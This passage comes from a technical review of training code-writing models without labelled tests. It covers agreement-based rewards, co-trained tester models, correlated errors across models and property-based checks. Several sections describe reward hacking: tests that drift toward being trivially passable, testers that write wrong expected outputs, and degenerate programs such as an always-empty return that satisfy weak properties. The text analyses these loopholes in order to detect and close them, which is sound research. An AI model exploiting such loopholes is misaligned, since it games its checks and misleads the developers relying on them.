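The reward works well in one of the paper's examples. The task is to count the arrays that satisfy certain limits, and the right answer for one probe was 2. Of the 16 programs, seven returned 2, four returned 3, three returned 0 and two returned 1. The correct programs were a minority, but 2 was still the most common answer because the wrong programs split among three others. Over all ten probes, the seven correct programs scored 1.0 and the other nine scored less.

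In the other example, a program has to add up the powers of a number and print "inf" if the sum exceeds a billion. All 16 programs gave the same output on all ten probes, but two of them were wrong. For one input, they printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". None of the probes had a sum just over the limit, so they didn't reveal the error.

Xu and colleagues then compared the scores with the hidden tests of LiveCodeBench:

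| | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among programs with a score of 1.0 | 44.2% | 51.9% |
| Wrong among programs scoring 0.9 or more | 50.7% | 54.6% |
| Wrong among programs scoring 0.5 or less | 92.0% | 91.3% |

A program that agrees with the majority on every probe is wrong about half the time, while one that often disagrees is almost certainly wrong. More probes help only a little, raising the probability that a correct program scores higher than a wrong one from 0.71 with one generated probe to 0.79 with ten and 0.80 with twenty.

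Some of this asymmetry arises because about 74% of the models' programs were wrong before training. For the 4B model, full agreement raised the chance that a program was correct from 26% to about 56%, and a score of 0.5 or less lowered it to 8%. Both results changed the odds by a similar factor, so they are about equally strong evidence. If a model solved most of its tasks, low agreement would probably be a less reliable sign of a wrong program.

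### Penalising disagreement

Xu and colleagues conclude that training should penalize programs with low agreement but not reinforce those with high agreement. On about two thirds of the LiveCodeBench problems, none of 16 samples from the untrained models was correct. Any agreement on those problems is on a wrong program, which ordinary GRPO would reinforce.

Their method, ERPO, calculates GRPO's usual advantages from the agreement scores, ranks the programs, and sets the advantages of the top half to zero. The remaining programs usually have negative advantages, so training makes the policy less likely to write them.

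Constant penalties spread probability over more and more alternatives, which makes the policy's output increasingly random. ERPO therefore also adds a penalty of

0.5 × max(0, H − 0.5)²

where H is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choice of each next token is. The penalty is zero until H exceeds 0.5.

Xu and colleagues trained the models on LiveCodeBench problems without showing them the hidden tests, then measured how many of the same problems the models solved. One comparison run used ordinary GRPO with the public tests, the few examples that come with a problem. Another left out the limit on entropy and penalised only programs that scored below 0.5.

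| Training signal | 4B, pass@1 | 4B, pass@16 | 8B, pass@1 | 8B, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 34.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |
| Agreement, with ordinary GRPO | 27.8% | 30.9% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| Penalties only, no entropy limit | 25.7% | 39.4% | 25.9% | 39.4% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% | 35.1% | 50.9% |
| Public tests, with ordinary GRPO | 33.8% | 35.4% | 32.1% | 37.1% |

Rewarding agreement directly made the policy slightly better on its first attempt and clearly worse over 16 attempts. Its samples had become more alike, and on some problems it no longer wrote the occasional correct program. With 256 samples per problem, the 4B model solved 31.9% of the problems after this training, compared with 40.1% before it and 51.9% after ERPO.

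Using only penalties had the opposite effect. Pass@16 rose because the programs became more varied, but pass@1 hardly changed. In the 8B run, the entropy then grew out of control and the policy collapsed after about 50 steps, so the table shows the last usable version of the policy.

ERPO improved both measures. The gain was stable across three runs of the 4B model and carried over to problems that the model had not trained on. On three other benchmarks, ERPO raised the 4B model's average pass@1 from 13.8% to 25.4%, while training on public tests raised it only to 14.3%. On BigCodeBench and DS-1000, which involve more ordinary programming with software libraries, separate ERPO runs raised pass@1 by 3.7 and 4.7 points.

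Surprisingly, a signal made by the model itself beat tests written by people. However, the public-test run also lacked the ranking rule and the limit on entropy, which might have helped it too. When the 4B model trained on CodeContests problems instead, public tests and ERPO gave about the same pass@1 on CodeContests, between 40% and 42%.

Xu and colleagues also didn't include a run that penalised programs at random. Such a run would help show how much of the gain comes from agreement, because Rahman and colleagues point to earlier work in which random rewards sometimes worked as well as true ones. Rewarding agreement directly gave weak results, which suggests that the update rule matters a lot.

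ERPO does not protect a correct minority either. In the interval example, it ignores four of the five programs with the misreading. The fifth falls in the lower half of the ranking and keeps its positive advantage. The three correct programs keep their negative advantages, so the policy still moves toward the misreading.

### Training the test writer as well

In ZeroCoder, Fan and colleagues use agreement between programs and complete tests to train one model to write both, alternating between the two roles. For each task, the model writes eight programs and eight tests, and every program runs on every test. A selector, such as CodeT, B4 or a simple count of passed tests, then picks a *consensus set* of programs from the resulting pass matrix. Each program in the set gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.

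The tests earn their reward from one program drawn at random from the consensus set:

reward = a + λm + f

- a is 1 if the chosen program passes the test and 0 if it fails.
- m comes from *mutants*, copies of the chosen program with small deliberate changes, such as "less than" in place of "less than or equal to". It is the share of mutants that fail the test.
- f is −1 if the test can't run and 0 otherwise.
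- λ rises gradually from 1.0 to 1.5 during training, so that the model first learns to write valid tests and then to write demanding ones.

The mutants are meant to stop the drift toward permissive tests. A test that every program passes earns a reward of 1, while one that the chosen program and half of its mutants pass earns 1.5 at the start and 1.75 at the end. In runs that also used ten labelled problems, removing the mutant-based part of the reward lowered the average coding score of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B from 42.2% to 35.3%.

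Mutants are variants of the chosen program, which may itself be wrong. The reward therefore favours tests that detect departures from that program's behaviour, even where that behaviour is mistaken. If the programs in the consensus set misread the interval exercise, the chosen program passes a test that wrongly expects [1,2], [2,3] back unchanged, and that test may also catch many mutants. If it does, it earns a higher reward than a harmless test with a single interval.

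Taken literally, the formula can also end up rewarding an invalid test more than a valid one. A test that every program fails catches all the mutants, so it earns 1.0 at the start and 1.5 at the end. A valid test that catches 30% of the mutants earns 1.3 at the start but only 1.45 at the end. This might help explain why, for the 7B model with one version of B4, the share of LiveCodeBench tests that a correct program passed fell from 84.4% to 75.2%, while the share of mutants that the tests caught rose from 6.2% to 20.1%.

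Even so, training without labels improved the code of all three models. The table gives the average of six pass@1 scores from four benchmarks. The B4 column has two results because Fan and colleagues tried two settings for its priors.

| Model | Before training | Most tests passed | CodeT | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0% | 18.8% | 20.2% | 19.5%, 19.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 33.6% | 34.6% | 34.6%, 33.5% |
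| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7% | 35.1% | 36.3% | 39.8%, 36.3% |

Most gains were between one and four points. No selector was best for every model, and changing one setting of B4 moved the 7B model's score by 3.5 points. A developer without labelled tasks cannot know which setting to use. The 7B model also gained least on the hardest problems. It solved 18.3% of 60 competition problems before training and between 11.7% and 18.3% afterwards.

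The tests improved too, but unevenly. Fan and colleagues averaged the share of valid tests and the share of mutants caught. By this measure, the smallest model's score rose from 17.6% to about 45%, while Qwen3-4B's stayed at about 50%. The coding gains seem to depend on also training the test writer, since they found that training only the code writer on the model's tests lowered the average coding score of all three models.

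The selector's mistakes can become more frequent during training. Fan and colleagues measured, at several points in the run, what share of the programs selected for 300 training tasks failed the official tests. With a fixed selection rule, this share fluctuated and sometimes rose, a problem they call *selector drift*. Each rule relies on assumptions about how reliable the programs and tests are, and training changes both. For instance, counting passed tests works well only while enough of the tests are right. A rule that suits the untrained model can therefore select poorly for the trained one. Adjusting B4 during training with ten labelled problems kept the share of wrong selections lower.

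Fan and colleagues trained for only 150 steps and tested coding with one attempt per problem. Their results therefore can't show whether the programs became less varied, as they did when Xu and colleagues rewarded agreement directly, or whether training would collapse in a longer run.

### Signs of trouble during training

A policy that learns from true answers also becomes more consistent, so rising agreement is not a warning by itself. How fast agreement rises can be informative, though. When Yang and colleagues trained on AIME 2024, the share of samples that gave the majority answer rose much faster when the reward came from majority votes than when it came from true answers. It soon reached its limit, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. A policy deserves a closer look if nearly all its samples agree on tasks that were once difficult for it.

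A clearer sign is rising agreement together with falling pass@k. When the 4B model was trained directly on agreement, its pass@1 rose by 1.8 points and its pass@16 fell by 3.5. Anyone tracking only the reward and pass@1 would have thought training was working. To detect the drop in pass@16, a developer needs a few hundred tasks with trusted tests and has to sample at least 16 programs per task at regular intervals during the run.

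Without trusted tests, a developer can still count how many different outputs the sampled programs give for each probe, and check whether the same output recurs across unrelated tasks. A program that ignores its input and prints a constant would be the coding counterpart of answering 0 to everything. But varied outputs don't prove that training is going well. The run that used only penalties produced more varied programs until it collapsed. In runs on eight mathematics problems with true rewards, Rahman and colleagues found that Llama's answers stayed more varied than Qwen's, although Llama improved less on new problems.

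When a selector supplies the reward, the developer should also measure how many of the selected programs fail trusted tests, and repeat the measurement as the policy changes. Rahman and colleagues advise against continuing the same training if the reward has levelled off and accuracy on separate tasks is flat.

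## Choosing a separate model to write the tests

With a consensus reward, every vote comes from the policy's own samples. A developer can instead have another model, the *tester*, write the tests. How much independence this adds depends on whether training can change the tester and whether the tester's errors differ from the policy's.

| Who writes the tests | Can training the policy change the tests? | Do the tester's errors differ from the policy's? |
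|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Yes | No |
| A frozen tester | No, but the policy can learn what the tests miss | Hardly, if the tester is a copy of the policy |
| A tester trained separately, with its own objective | Only indirectly, because the tester adapts to the policy's programs | Depends on the model it started from and on what corrects it |
| A tester from another model family | No, if it is frozen | Partly |

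### Frozen testers

A *frozen tester* is a model, such as an earlier version of the policy, whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Chambon and colleagues used an earlier version to write their input generators, because a model already trained on rewards might have narrowed to a few patterns and so produce less varied inputs. They took the expected outputs from human solutions, so if the tester misread a problem, it could make the inputs weaker but could not put wrong answers into the tests.

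Frozen testers are riskier when they also write the expected outputs. Fan and colleagues ran two control experiments for ZeroCoder in which they trained the model only to write code. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed all the generated tests and 0 otherwise. In one control, the original model wrote the tests before training began. In the other, the tests were sampled during training. The table gives the average of six coding scores:

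| Model | Before training | Tests fixed in advance | Tests sampled during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.0% | 17.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.4% | 29.6% | 30.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% |

All six runs ended below the starting score, though the smaller drops could be due to chance. Much of the 7B model's loss comes from a set of 60 competition problems. It solved 11 of them before training, 3 after training on the fixed tests and 5 after training on the sampled ones. Its LiveCodeBench score stayed the same in the first run and rose three points in the second.

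Only the first control clearly used a frozen tester. Fan and colleagues attribute both results to a tester that did not improve along with the coder, but they don't specify which weights generated the tests in the second control. ZeroCoder uses one model as both coder and tester, so those tests may have come from the model as it was being trained.

That would matter because training a model only to write code also changes the tests it writes. After the second control, a correct program passed 81.9% of Qwen3-4B's LiveCodeBench tests, down from 99.4%. For the 1.5B model, the share rose from 17.5% to 52.9%. So when the policy writes its own tests, the reward can shift during training even if the policy isn't rewarded for writing them.

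A frozen tester worked much better in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, who developed CURE. They used CURE to train a small tester, ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, and then used its tests as the reward for training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for 150 steps. The 14B model improved at writing both code and tests about as much as it did with labelled tests.

The tester did, however, learn from labelled data. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, points out that CURE needs no reference programs but uses trusted tests during training. The 14B model therefore benefited indirectly from those labels.

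### Why one frozen tester helped and another did not

The most likely explanation is the quality of the tests. On LiveCodeBench, 86.8% of ReasonFlux-Coder-4B's tests were correct, compared with 35.7% of the untrained 14B model's. On CodeContests, the figures were 72.2% and 43.8%. CURE had also rewarded the tester for catching wrong programs.

The tests in ZeroCoder's controls caught few bugs. Before training, 84.4% of the 7B model's LiveCodeBench tests were valid, but the average test caught only 6.2% of the mutants of a correct program, so many wrong programs could pass.

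Requiring programs to pass every test may also have penalized correct code. If each of a suite's eight tests has an independent 84.4% chance of being right, all eight are right only 26% of the time.

The two testers' accuracies, 84.4% and 86.8%, can't be compared directly because the papers used different prompts and different selections of problems. Both papers also measured Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on LiveCodeBench, and CURE found that only 20.6% of that model's tests were correct. A model can also score well by copying the examples from a task description, which are correct but often easy to pass. That would fit the low mutant score, although neither paper checks for it.

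The testers also differed in strength relative to the policy. ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, which reasons at length before it answers, solved 74.9% of LiveCodeBench problems, while the larger 14B model it was testing solved 33.5%. The 14B model was unlikely to surpass that tester in 150 steps. In ZeroCoder's first control, the tester was the policy's own starting point, so any progress would have put the policy ahead of it.

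A more controlled comparison comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *ATGen*. They trained the same Qwen2.5-3B coder with tests from three testers, each with 7 billion parameters. One was an ordinary Qwen2.5 model that they only prompted. Another, UTGen, had learned from a fixed collection of faulty programs and tests. The third was their own ATGen, which they had trained with reinforcement learning. They had already measured all three testers on 911 faulty programs:

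| Tester | Tests with the right expected output | Tests that were right and exposed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.6% | 14.4% |
| UTGen | 31.8% | 16.2% |
| ATGen | 74.4% | 37.0% |

The coder trained with ATGen's tests did best on both APPS and Codeforces problems, which supports the view that tester quality matters. But the best tester led in both accuracy and catching faults, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

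The training curves suggest that the coder paired with the weakest tester passed few of its tests. The coder's total reward levelled off at about 0.7. This total was the average of three parts, and the two that covered only the format of the answer had already reached 1, so the third, the share of tests passed, must have been only about 0.1. Nearly three quarters of that tester's expected outputs were wrong, so even a perfect program would have failed most of the tests.

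### Training a tester to find faults

A frozen tester can't adapt when the coder learns to pass its tests. Continuing to train the tester lets it adapt, but its reward must not rise with the coder's score. One option is to give the two models opposing rewards, so that the tester's reward rises when the coder's programs fail.

Giving the coder and the tester opposed rewards removes the incentive for self-collusion but rewards wrong tests. For the interval exercise, a tester could take the input [1,2], [2,3] and write [7,9] as the expected output. Every correct program would fail, and the tester would get the maximum reward. This setup therefore needs some outside check on whether a test is right.

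In ATGen, a reference solution provides that check. The tester is given a task and a faulty program and writes one test. It earns a reward if the reference solution returns the test's expected output, and a further reward if the test is right and the faulty program fails it.

Li and colleagues also made the faults harder to find as training went on. They sampled programs from GPT-4o-mini, and those that passed the tester's current test but failed the human-written tests became the tester's next targets. For the 7B tester, most of the gain came from reinforcement learning on a fixed set of faulty programs, which raised the share of tests that were right and exposed the fault from 14.4% to 34.0%. Adding the harder faults raised it to 37.0%.

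Training the tester on deliberately planted bugs worked less well than on natural ones. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to write programs with hidden flaws, and a tester trained on those programs exposed 32.7% of the faults, compared with 36.2% for one trained on the model's ordinary mistakes.

They also found that the inputs most likely to expose a fault are the hardest to write expected outputs for. In one run, they rewarded the tester for inputs on which the faulty program gave a wrong answer, even if the tester's expected output was wrong. The share of such inputs was 62.6%, compared with 47.1% under the normal reward. But the share of correct expected outputs fell from 65.6% to 44.7%, and the share of tests that were right and exposed the fault stayed at about 30%. If a reference solution had supplied the outputs, about twice as many tests would have been useful.

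*RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which both models keep learning. The tester learns to catch the coder's bugs while the coder learns to pass the tests. A tester with 3 billion parameters ended up writing better tests than GPT-4.1.

### How Code-A1 trains two models against each other

Wang and colleagues developed Code-A1, which trains a coder and a tester at the same time. (They are a different group from the developers of CURE.) Both models start from the same version of Qwen2.5-Coder, but each has its own weights and its own reward. For each task, training works as follows:

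1. The coder writes eight programs.
2. The tester reads the task and one of the programs, then writes eight suites of five tests aimed at that program. It does this for every program.
3. A computer runs each test's input on a reference solution. If the expected output is wrong, the reference's output replaces it. Duplicate tests and inputs that cause an error are discarded.
4. Each program runs on its own new tests and on stored tests from earlier in training.
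5. Both models receive their rewards and are updated with GRPO.

The paper calls the stored tests the Mistake Book. For each task, it lists the tests that the coder has failed, with a count for each test. The count goes up when a program fails the test and down when a program passes it, and the test leaves the list when its count reaches zero. The Mistake Book is meant to stop the coder from reintroducing a bug that it had fixed.

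Let H be the share of stored tests that a program passes, and N the share of new tests. The coder's reward is

(H + N) / 2

with N averaged over all the suites written for that program. If there are no stored tests, the reward is N alone. For each suite, the tester earns

½V + ½ · (H − N + 1) / 2

where N now refers to that suite alone and V is the share of its tests that were valid as written. A test whose expected output needed correcting counts as invalid here, although the corrected version still tests the coder.

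For example, suppose a program passes 80% of the stored tests. The table shows what three different suites would earn:

| New suite | V | N | Tester's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, all tests valid | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| Trivial, all tests valid | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Hard, two of five expected outputs wrong | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.65 |

The tester earns the most reward for tests that are both hard and correct, but it earns more for a trivial suite than for a hard one with two mistakes. This trade-off depends on how heavily the reward weights validity and difficulty. When the reward counted only validity, the tester drifted toward trivial tests. When it counted only difficulty, training became unstable and the tests got worse.

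### Why the tester can read the code

Code-A1 removes the incentive for self-collusion, because an easy test only lowers the tester's reward. The tester can therefore look for weaknesses in a particular program.

In one example, the task was to find all the different sets of three numbers in a list that add up to a target. The coder's program could return the same set twice, but it passed the eight tests that came with the task and the tests the tester wrote before training. After training, the tester tried the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0. The only correct answer is the set [−2, 1, 1], and the program exposed its bug by returning that set more than once.

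Removing the tester's access to the code lowered the 1.5B coder's average score from 56.95% to 55.00%. Removing only the Mistake Book lowered it to 55.78%.

These results seem to conflict with those of Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that models wrote worse tests when they could see the faulty code, because the tests often asserted the code's wrong answers. The reference solution probably explains the difference. If the coder treats touching intervals as separate and the tester copies that mistake, the reference solution changes the expected output to [1,3] before the test reaches the coder, which makes the test useful. Separate weights and opposed rewards would not have corrected the expected output.

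### Results, and how much separation contributed

Wang and colleagues trained models of three sizes on 9,688 problems from KodCode. They compared Code-A1 with training on the dataset's own tests, which they call human-annotated, and with self-play, in which one model wrote both code and tests but could not see the code while writing the tests. The table gives the average of three coding benchmarks, with 32 attempts per problem:

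| Model size | Before training | Dataset's tests | Self-play | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3B | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7B | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 came first at every size, but it led the dataset's tests by at most about one point, and by only 0.35 at 7B. With one result for each setting, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

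The results also don't show that Code-A1 matches human-written tests. Models wrote KodCode's tests, and Ye and colleagues found them too easy, so beating them means less than the label suggests.

Using a separate model doesn't fully explain the gains either, because training also used the reference solution to check and correct every new test. After training, only about 37% of the tests the 7B tester wrote for a separate benchmark of real-world functions were correct. The tester may have been more accurate on the training problems, but a coder graded on tests with that many errors would often have lost reward for correct code.

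Another run with the 1.5B models supports this. The tester wrote only the inputs, and the reference supplied all the expected outputs. The coder's average was 56.59%, just 0.36 points below the full method, although the tester became much worse at writing complete tests. The tester therefore seems to have helped train the coder mainly by choosing inputs.

A separate tester that couldn't see the code did no better than self-play. The 1.5B coder reached 55.00% with the separate tester and 55.88% when one model did both jobs under the same restriction. Both versions used the same reference check, so the advantage of two models in these experiments came from letting the tester read the code safely.

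Wang and colleagues also had different testers write fixed sets of tests, which they used to train the 1.5B coder in the ordinary way. The coder reached 55.40% with the untrained tester's tests and 56.75% with the Code-A1 tester's. In ZeroCoder's control, fixed tests from an untrained 1.5B model made the coder slightly worse. The Code-A1 paper does not say whether the reference solution corrected the fixed tests. If it did, that could explain why the results differ, since fewer than one in five of the untrained tester's tests were correct on the separate benchmark.

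Code-A1 acknowledges that its method depends on reference solutions and suggests that agreement among several programs might replace them. That would bring back the problem of shared misreadings.

### Testers from another model family

Two models with separate weights can still make the same errors. Both Code-A1 models came from the same checkpoint, so they could misread "overlapping" in the same way. A tester from another developer was trained on different data with different methods, so it should share fewer of the policy's mistakes.

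Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

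Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy and other features. Accuracy mattered more on Helm. In Kim and colleagues' regression, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, or about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

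Models from different companies can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

A more accurate tester may still be the better choice, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the policy gets 30% of tasks wrong. One tester also gets 30% wrong and repeats the policy's answer on 40% of the tasks they both get wrong. A stronger tester gets only 10% wrong but repeats the policy's answer on 60% of those they both get wrong. If each tester's failures are independent of the policy's, the weaker tester confirms a wrong answer on 3.6% of tasks and the stronger one on 1.8%. If each tester fails only on tasks that the policy also gets wrong, the figures rise to 12% and 6%.

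Kim and colleagues also used individual models as judges, scoring other models by whether their answers matched the judge's own. Judges scored weaker models too high, especially those from the judge's own company, because wrong answers that they shared were marked correct. Stronger models scored too low because judges marked their correct answers wrong on questions the judges had missed. A frozen tester could cause the same problem once the policy surpasses it, by rejecting correct programs on tasks that the tester gets wrong.

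A model's developer is a rough guide to its independence. Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a better one in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They collected up to 50 answers from each of 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used compression to measure how much two models' answers had in common. Texts that share many patterns take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. They removed the similarity that came only from character frequencies, which left similarity in how the text was put together.

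They then compared this measure with how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on ten other benchmarks, none of which involved writing code. A shared-error score of 0 means no more overlap than chance would predict, and 1 is the maximum. The average was 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the least similar pairs, so even the least similar pairs shared more errors than chance would predict.

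The association was modest, with a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and similarity of meaning, but it was in the same direction on all ten benchmarks. In the simpler comparison, similarity of meaning between answers had almost no relation to shared errors. A developer could use the compression measure to shortlist testers without access to any model's internals. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

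These percentages don't apply directly to code. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, while a program can return almost anything, so two unrelated mistakes are less likely to match. But a shared misreading can still produce the same wrong output. In the closest evidence from code, Cuadron and Gupta found that some models accepted their own wrong programs much more often than other models' wrong programs.

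CURE used a test-writing model from a different family than the coder to select programs, but not to train the coder. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 programs per task, and CURE used model-written tests to choose one. Average accuracy over five benchmarks was 5.5 points higher with tests from ReasonFlux-Coder-4B, a Qwen model, than with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. With GPT-4.1-mini in place of GPT-4o-mini, the gain was 1.8 points. But ReasonFlux-Coder-4B had been trained to write tests, so the gains may have come from better tests rather than from the tester and coder making different errors.

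A direct comparison would train the same coder twice, once with a tester from its own model family and once with a tester from another. The two testers would need to be equally accurate and equally good at catching faults. None of the training experiments in ZeroCoder, CURE, ATGen or Code-A1 did this. ATGen's tester was trained on programs from GPT-4o-mini, but wherever these papers used generated tests to train a coder, the coder and the tester were both Qwen models.

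A developer can still compare candidate testers before training by using tasks with trusted tests to measure p00, the probability that a wrong program from the policy passes a wrong test from the tester. This is the closest counterpart in code to Kim and colleagues' measure of agreement on wrong answers. CURE's analysis gives a condition under which fewer of the tester's tests have to be correct when p00 is lower. A tester from another family is worth its extra cost if it lowers p00 on the policy's own mistakes without writing many more wrong tests.

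## Adding checks that need no expected output

A separate tester still has to write expected outputs. Property checks avoid this step because they test only for what all correct outputs have in common.

Checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check a sorted list, a test only has to confirm that the list is in order and contains the same items as the input. The same check works for every input, so a developer can run it on thousands of them.

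### How property-based testing works

Claessen and Hughes (2000), in *QuickCheck*, introduced the tool that made this kind of testing popular. The user writes a property as a short function that returns true or false, and QuickCheck runs it on 100 random inputs. Their first example is a function that reverses a list. It has these properties, among others:

reverse(xs + ys) = reverse(ys) + reverse(xs)

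reverse(reverse(xs)) = xs

Here, + joins two lists. A program that returns its input unchanged satisfies the second equation but not the first. Reversal is the only function that satisfies the first equation and leaves every one-item list unchanged.

A property-based test needs a *generator* to produce its inputs, and a poorly designed one can make the test almost worthless. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts a number into an ordered list by generating random lists and discarding the unordered ones. Of the 100 lists that remained, 81 had at most one item, because short lists are more likely to be in order by chance. They solved this with a generator that builds ordered lists directly.

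When a property fails, newer tools such as Hypothesis, a Python library, *shrink* the failing input. They remove items or reduce numbers, run the program again, and keep each change that still produces a failure. Suppose a program leaves touching intervals separate and fails on [4,9], [17,30], [30,52]. The tool might drop the first interval and then reduce the numbers until it reaches [0,1], [1,2]. A developer can then quickly see what went wrong and whether the mistake is in the program or the property. Shrinking doesn't affect a pass/fail reward, but it helps people check the properties and helps models repair code.

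### Comparing two runs of the same program

Some conditions link the outputs for two related inputs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed checking such conditions when nobody can say what the right output is. One example is a program that finds the shortest path between two points, a and c, in a network. In a large network, it is hard to confirm that a path is the shortest. But if every connection works in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must equal the distance from a to c. And if the path passes through b, the shortest distances from c to b and from b to a must add up to the same total. Running the program again on these pairs exposed a bug that a single run would have missed.

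Such a rule is a *metamorphic relation*. The tester starts with a source input, changes it in a set way to get a follow-up input, and compares the two outputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) notes that testers need to define a relation only once to apply it to any number of generated inputs.

In the interval exercise, the source input [1,3] can be split into [1,2], [2,3]. The two inputs cover the same numbers, so the result must not change. A correct program returns [1,3] both times. A program that treats touching intervals as separate returns [1,3] the first time and [1,2], [2,3] the second, so it fails the check even though nobody wrote down the right answer.

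The relation also supplies touching intervals, which random generation tends to miss, because splitting any interval of nonzero length produces two that touch.

If a relation is broken, at least one of the two outputs is wrong, but the check doesn't show which one. A relation that holds does not prove that the program is correct. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes relations as necessary properties of the intended function, and a wrong program can have those properties too.

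### Wrong programs that pass

Suppose a developer rewards programs that satisfy the splitting relation and always return a sorted list of intervals with no points in common. A program that always returns an empty list earns the full reward, because its two outputs are always equal and an empty list has no intervals that could be out of order or share a point.

A program that returns one interval from the smallest endpoint to the largest also passes, because splitting an interval doesn't change those endpoints and a single interval has no other interval to overlap with.

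GRPO would strongly reinforce either program. If seven of eight sampled programs contain the misreading and the eighth returns an empty list, the eighth gets an advantage of about +2.65.

The missing condition is that the output must cover exactly the points the input intervals cover. The empty list fails on any input with at least one interval. The single interval fails when the input has a gap. For [1,2] and [5,6], the single interval is [1,6], which covers 3 although neither input interval does.

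| Program | Splitting relation | Sorted, no shared points | Covers the same points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | pass | pass | pass |
| Leaves touching intervals separate | fail | fail | pass |
| Always returns an empty list | pass | pass | fail |
| Returns smallest to largest endpoint | pass | pass | fail |

Together, the last two columns allow only one output for each input, so they define the task completely, as the two conditions do for reversal. The splitting relation adds no requirement to them, but it is still a good source of touching intervals.

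A check that tested only whole numbers would wrongly accept [1,4] as the result for [1,2], [3,4], because both cover 1, 2, 3 and 4. A safe version tests every endpoint in the input and output, plus the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring endpoints.

Giving partial credit for each check would bring back some of the problem. A program that always returns an empty list passes two of the three checks and would earn 0.67. The program with the misreading passes only one and would earn 0.33, although it is much closer to correct.

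A weak set of properties is as easy to satisfy as a permissive test, however many inputs the generator produces. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that checks only whether a sorting function's output is in order, so a function that drops some of the items still passes.

A developer can look for such gaps before training by writing a few deliberately useless programs, such as one that returns nothing, one that returns a constant and one that returns its input. If any of them passes on a wide range of inputs, the properties need another condition. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) similarly recommends probing for loopholes in the program that computes the reward before a model trains on it.

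### Misreadings in model-written properties

If the policy writes the properties, its misreading can enter them too. A policy that misunderstands "overlapping" might require that no two output intervals share more than one point. Together with the condition on covered points, this property accepts both [1,3] and [1,2], [2,3]. The misreading goes undetected, but no correct program fails, so J is 0 instead of the −1 from the faulty expected output.

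Other misread properties do as much harm as a wrong expected output. For example, if the policy writes a check that requires splitting an interval to add one interval to the result, every correct program fails it and J is −1 again.

Some evidence suggests that properties are easier for models to write than solutions. In *PGS* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 63% of 100 LiveCodeBench problems, but for 87% it wrote a valid property that distinguished correct programs from incorrect ones. On the 34 hard problems, it solved 32% and wrote such a property for 76%. Discarding properties that contradicted the public examples raised the overall 87% to 93%.

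Properties can be hard to write correctly, however. Claessen and Hughes wrote a program that makes two symbolic expressions equal by filling in their variables, a task they knew well. QuickCheck found errors in the properties they wrote for the program but none in the program itself, and they thought that getting the properties right may have taken more work than writing the program. Relations between runs can also be wrong. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), people usually guess relations or mine them from existing material, so the relations may be invalid. The paper describes mathematical optimization as a rare exception because theory supplies provably valid relations.

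Most measurements of model-written properties come from existing software. In a 2023 study by Vikram and others, cited in *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025), models used the documentation of 40 Python functions to write property tests for them. With the best model and prompt, only 41% of the tests ran without error and passed on the real code. The tests captured at most 21% of the documented properties.

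Maaz and colleagues let an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 read the code, run its own tests and revise those that seemed to raise false alarms. It produced 984 bug reports across 100 Python packages. The researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that the model had rated highest, and judged 56% to be real bugs. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score on a stricter rating scale, 18 were real. One of these bugs was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function that should never return negative numbers occasionally did.

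Some of the false alarms arose because the agent misread what the code was meant to do. It assumed, partly from the name, that a class called LookupDict would behave like Python's built-in dictionary, but the developers had not intended that. It also reported that a function for calculating the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because the function also supports a different calendar.

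Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3-Flash, on ten large programs, including databases and compilers. They filed 180 bug reports, of which 44 duplicated reports by other people. Of the remaining 136, maintainers had confirmed 65, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest. The low rejection rate is encouraging, though maintainers may respond first to the clearest bugs.

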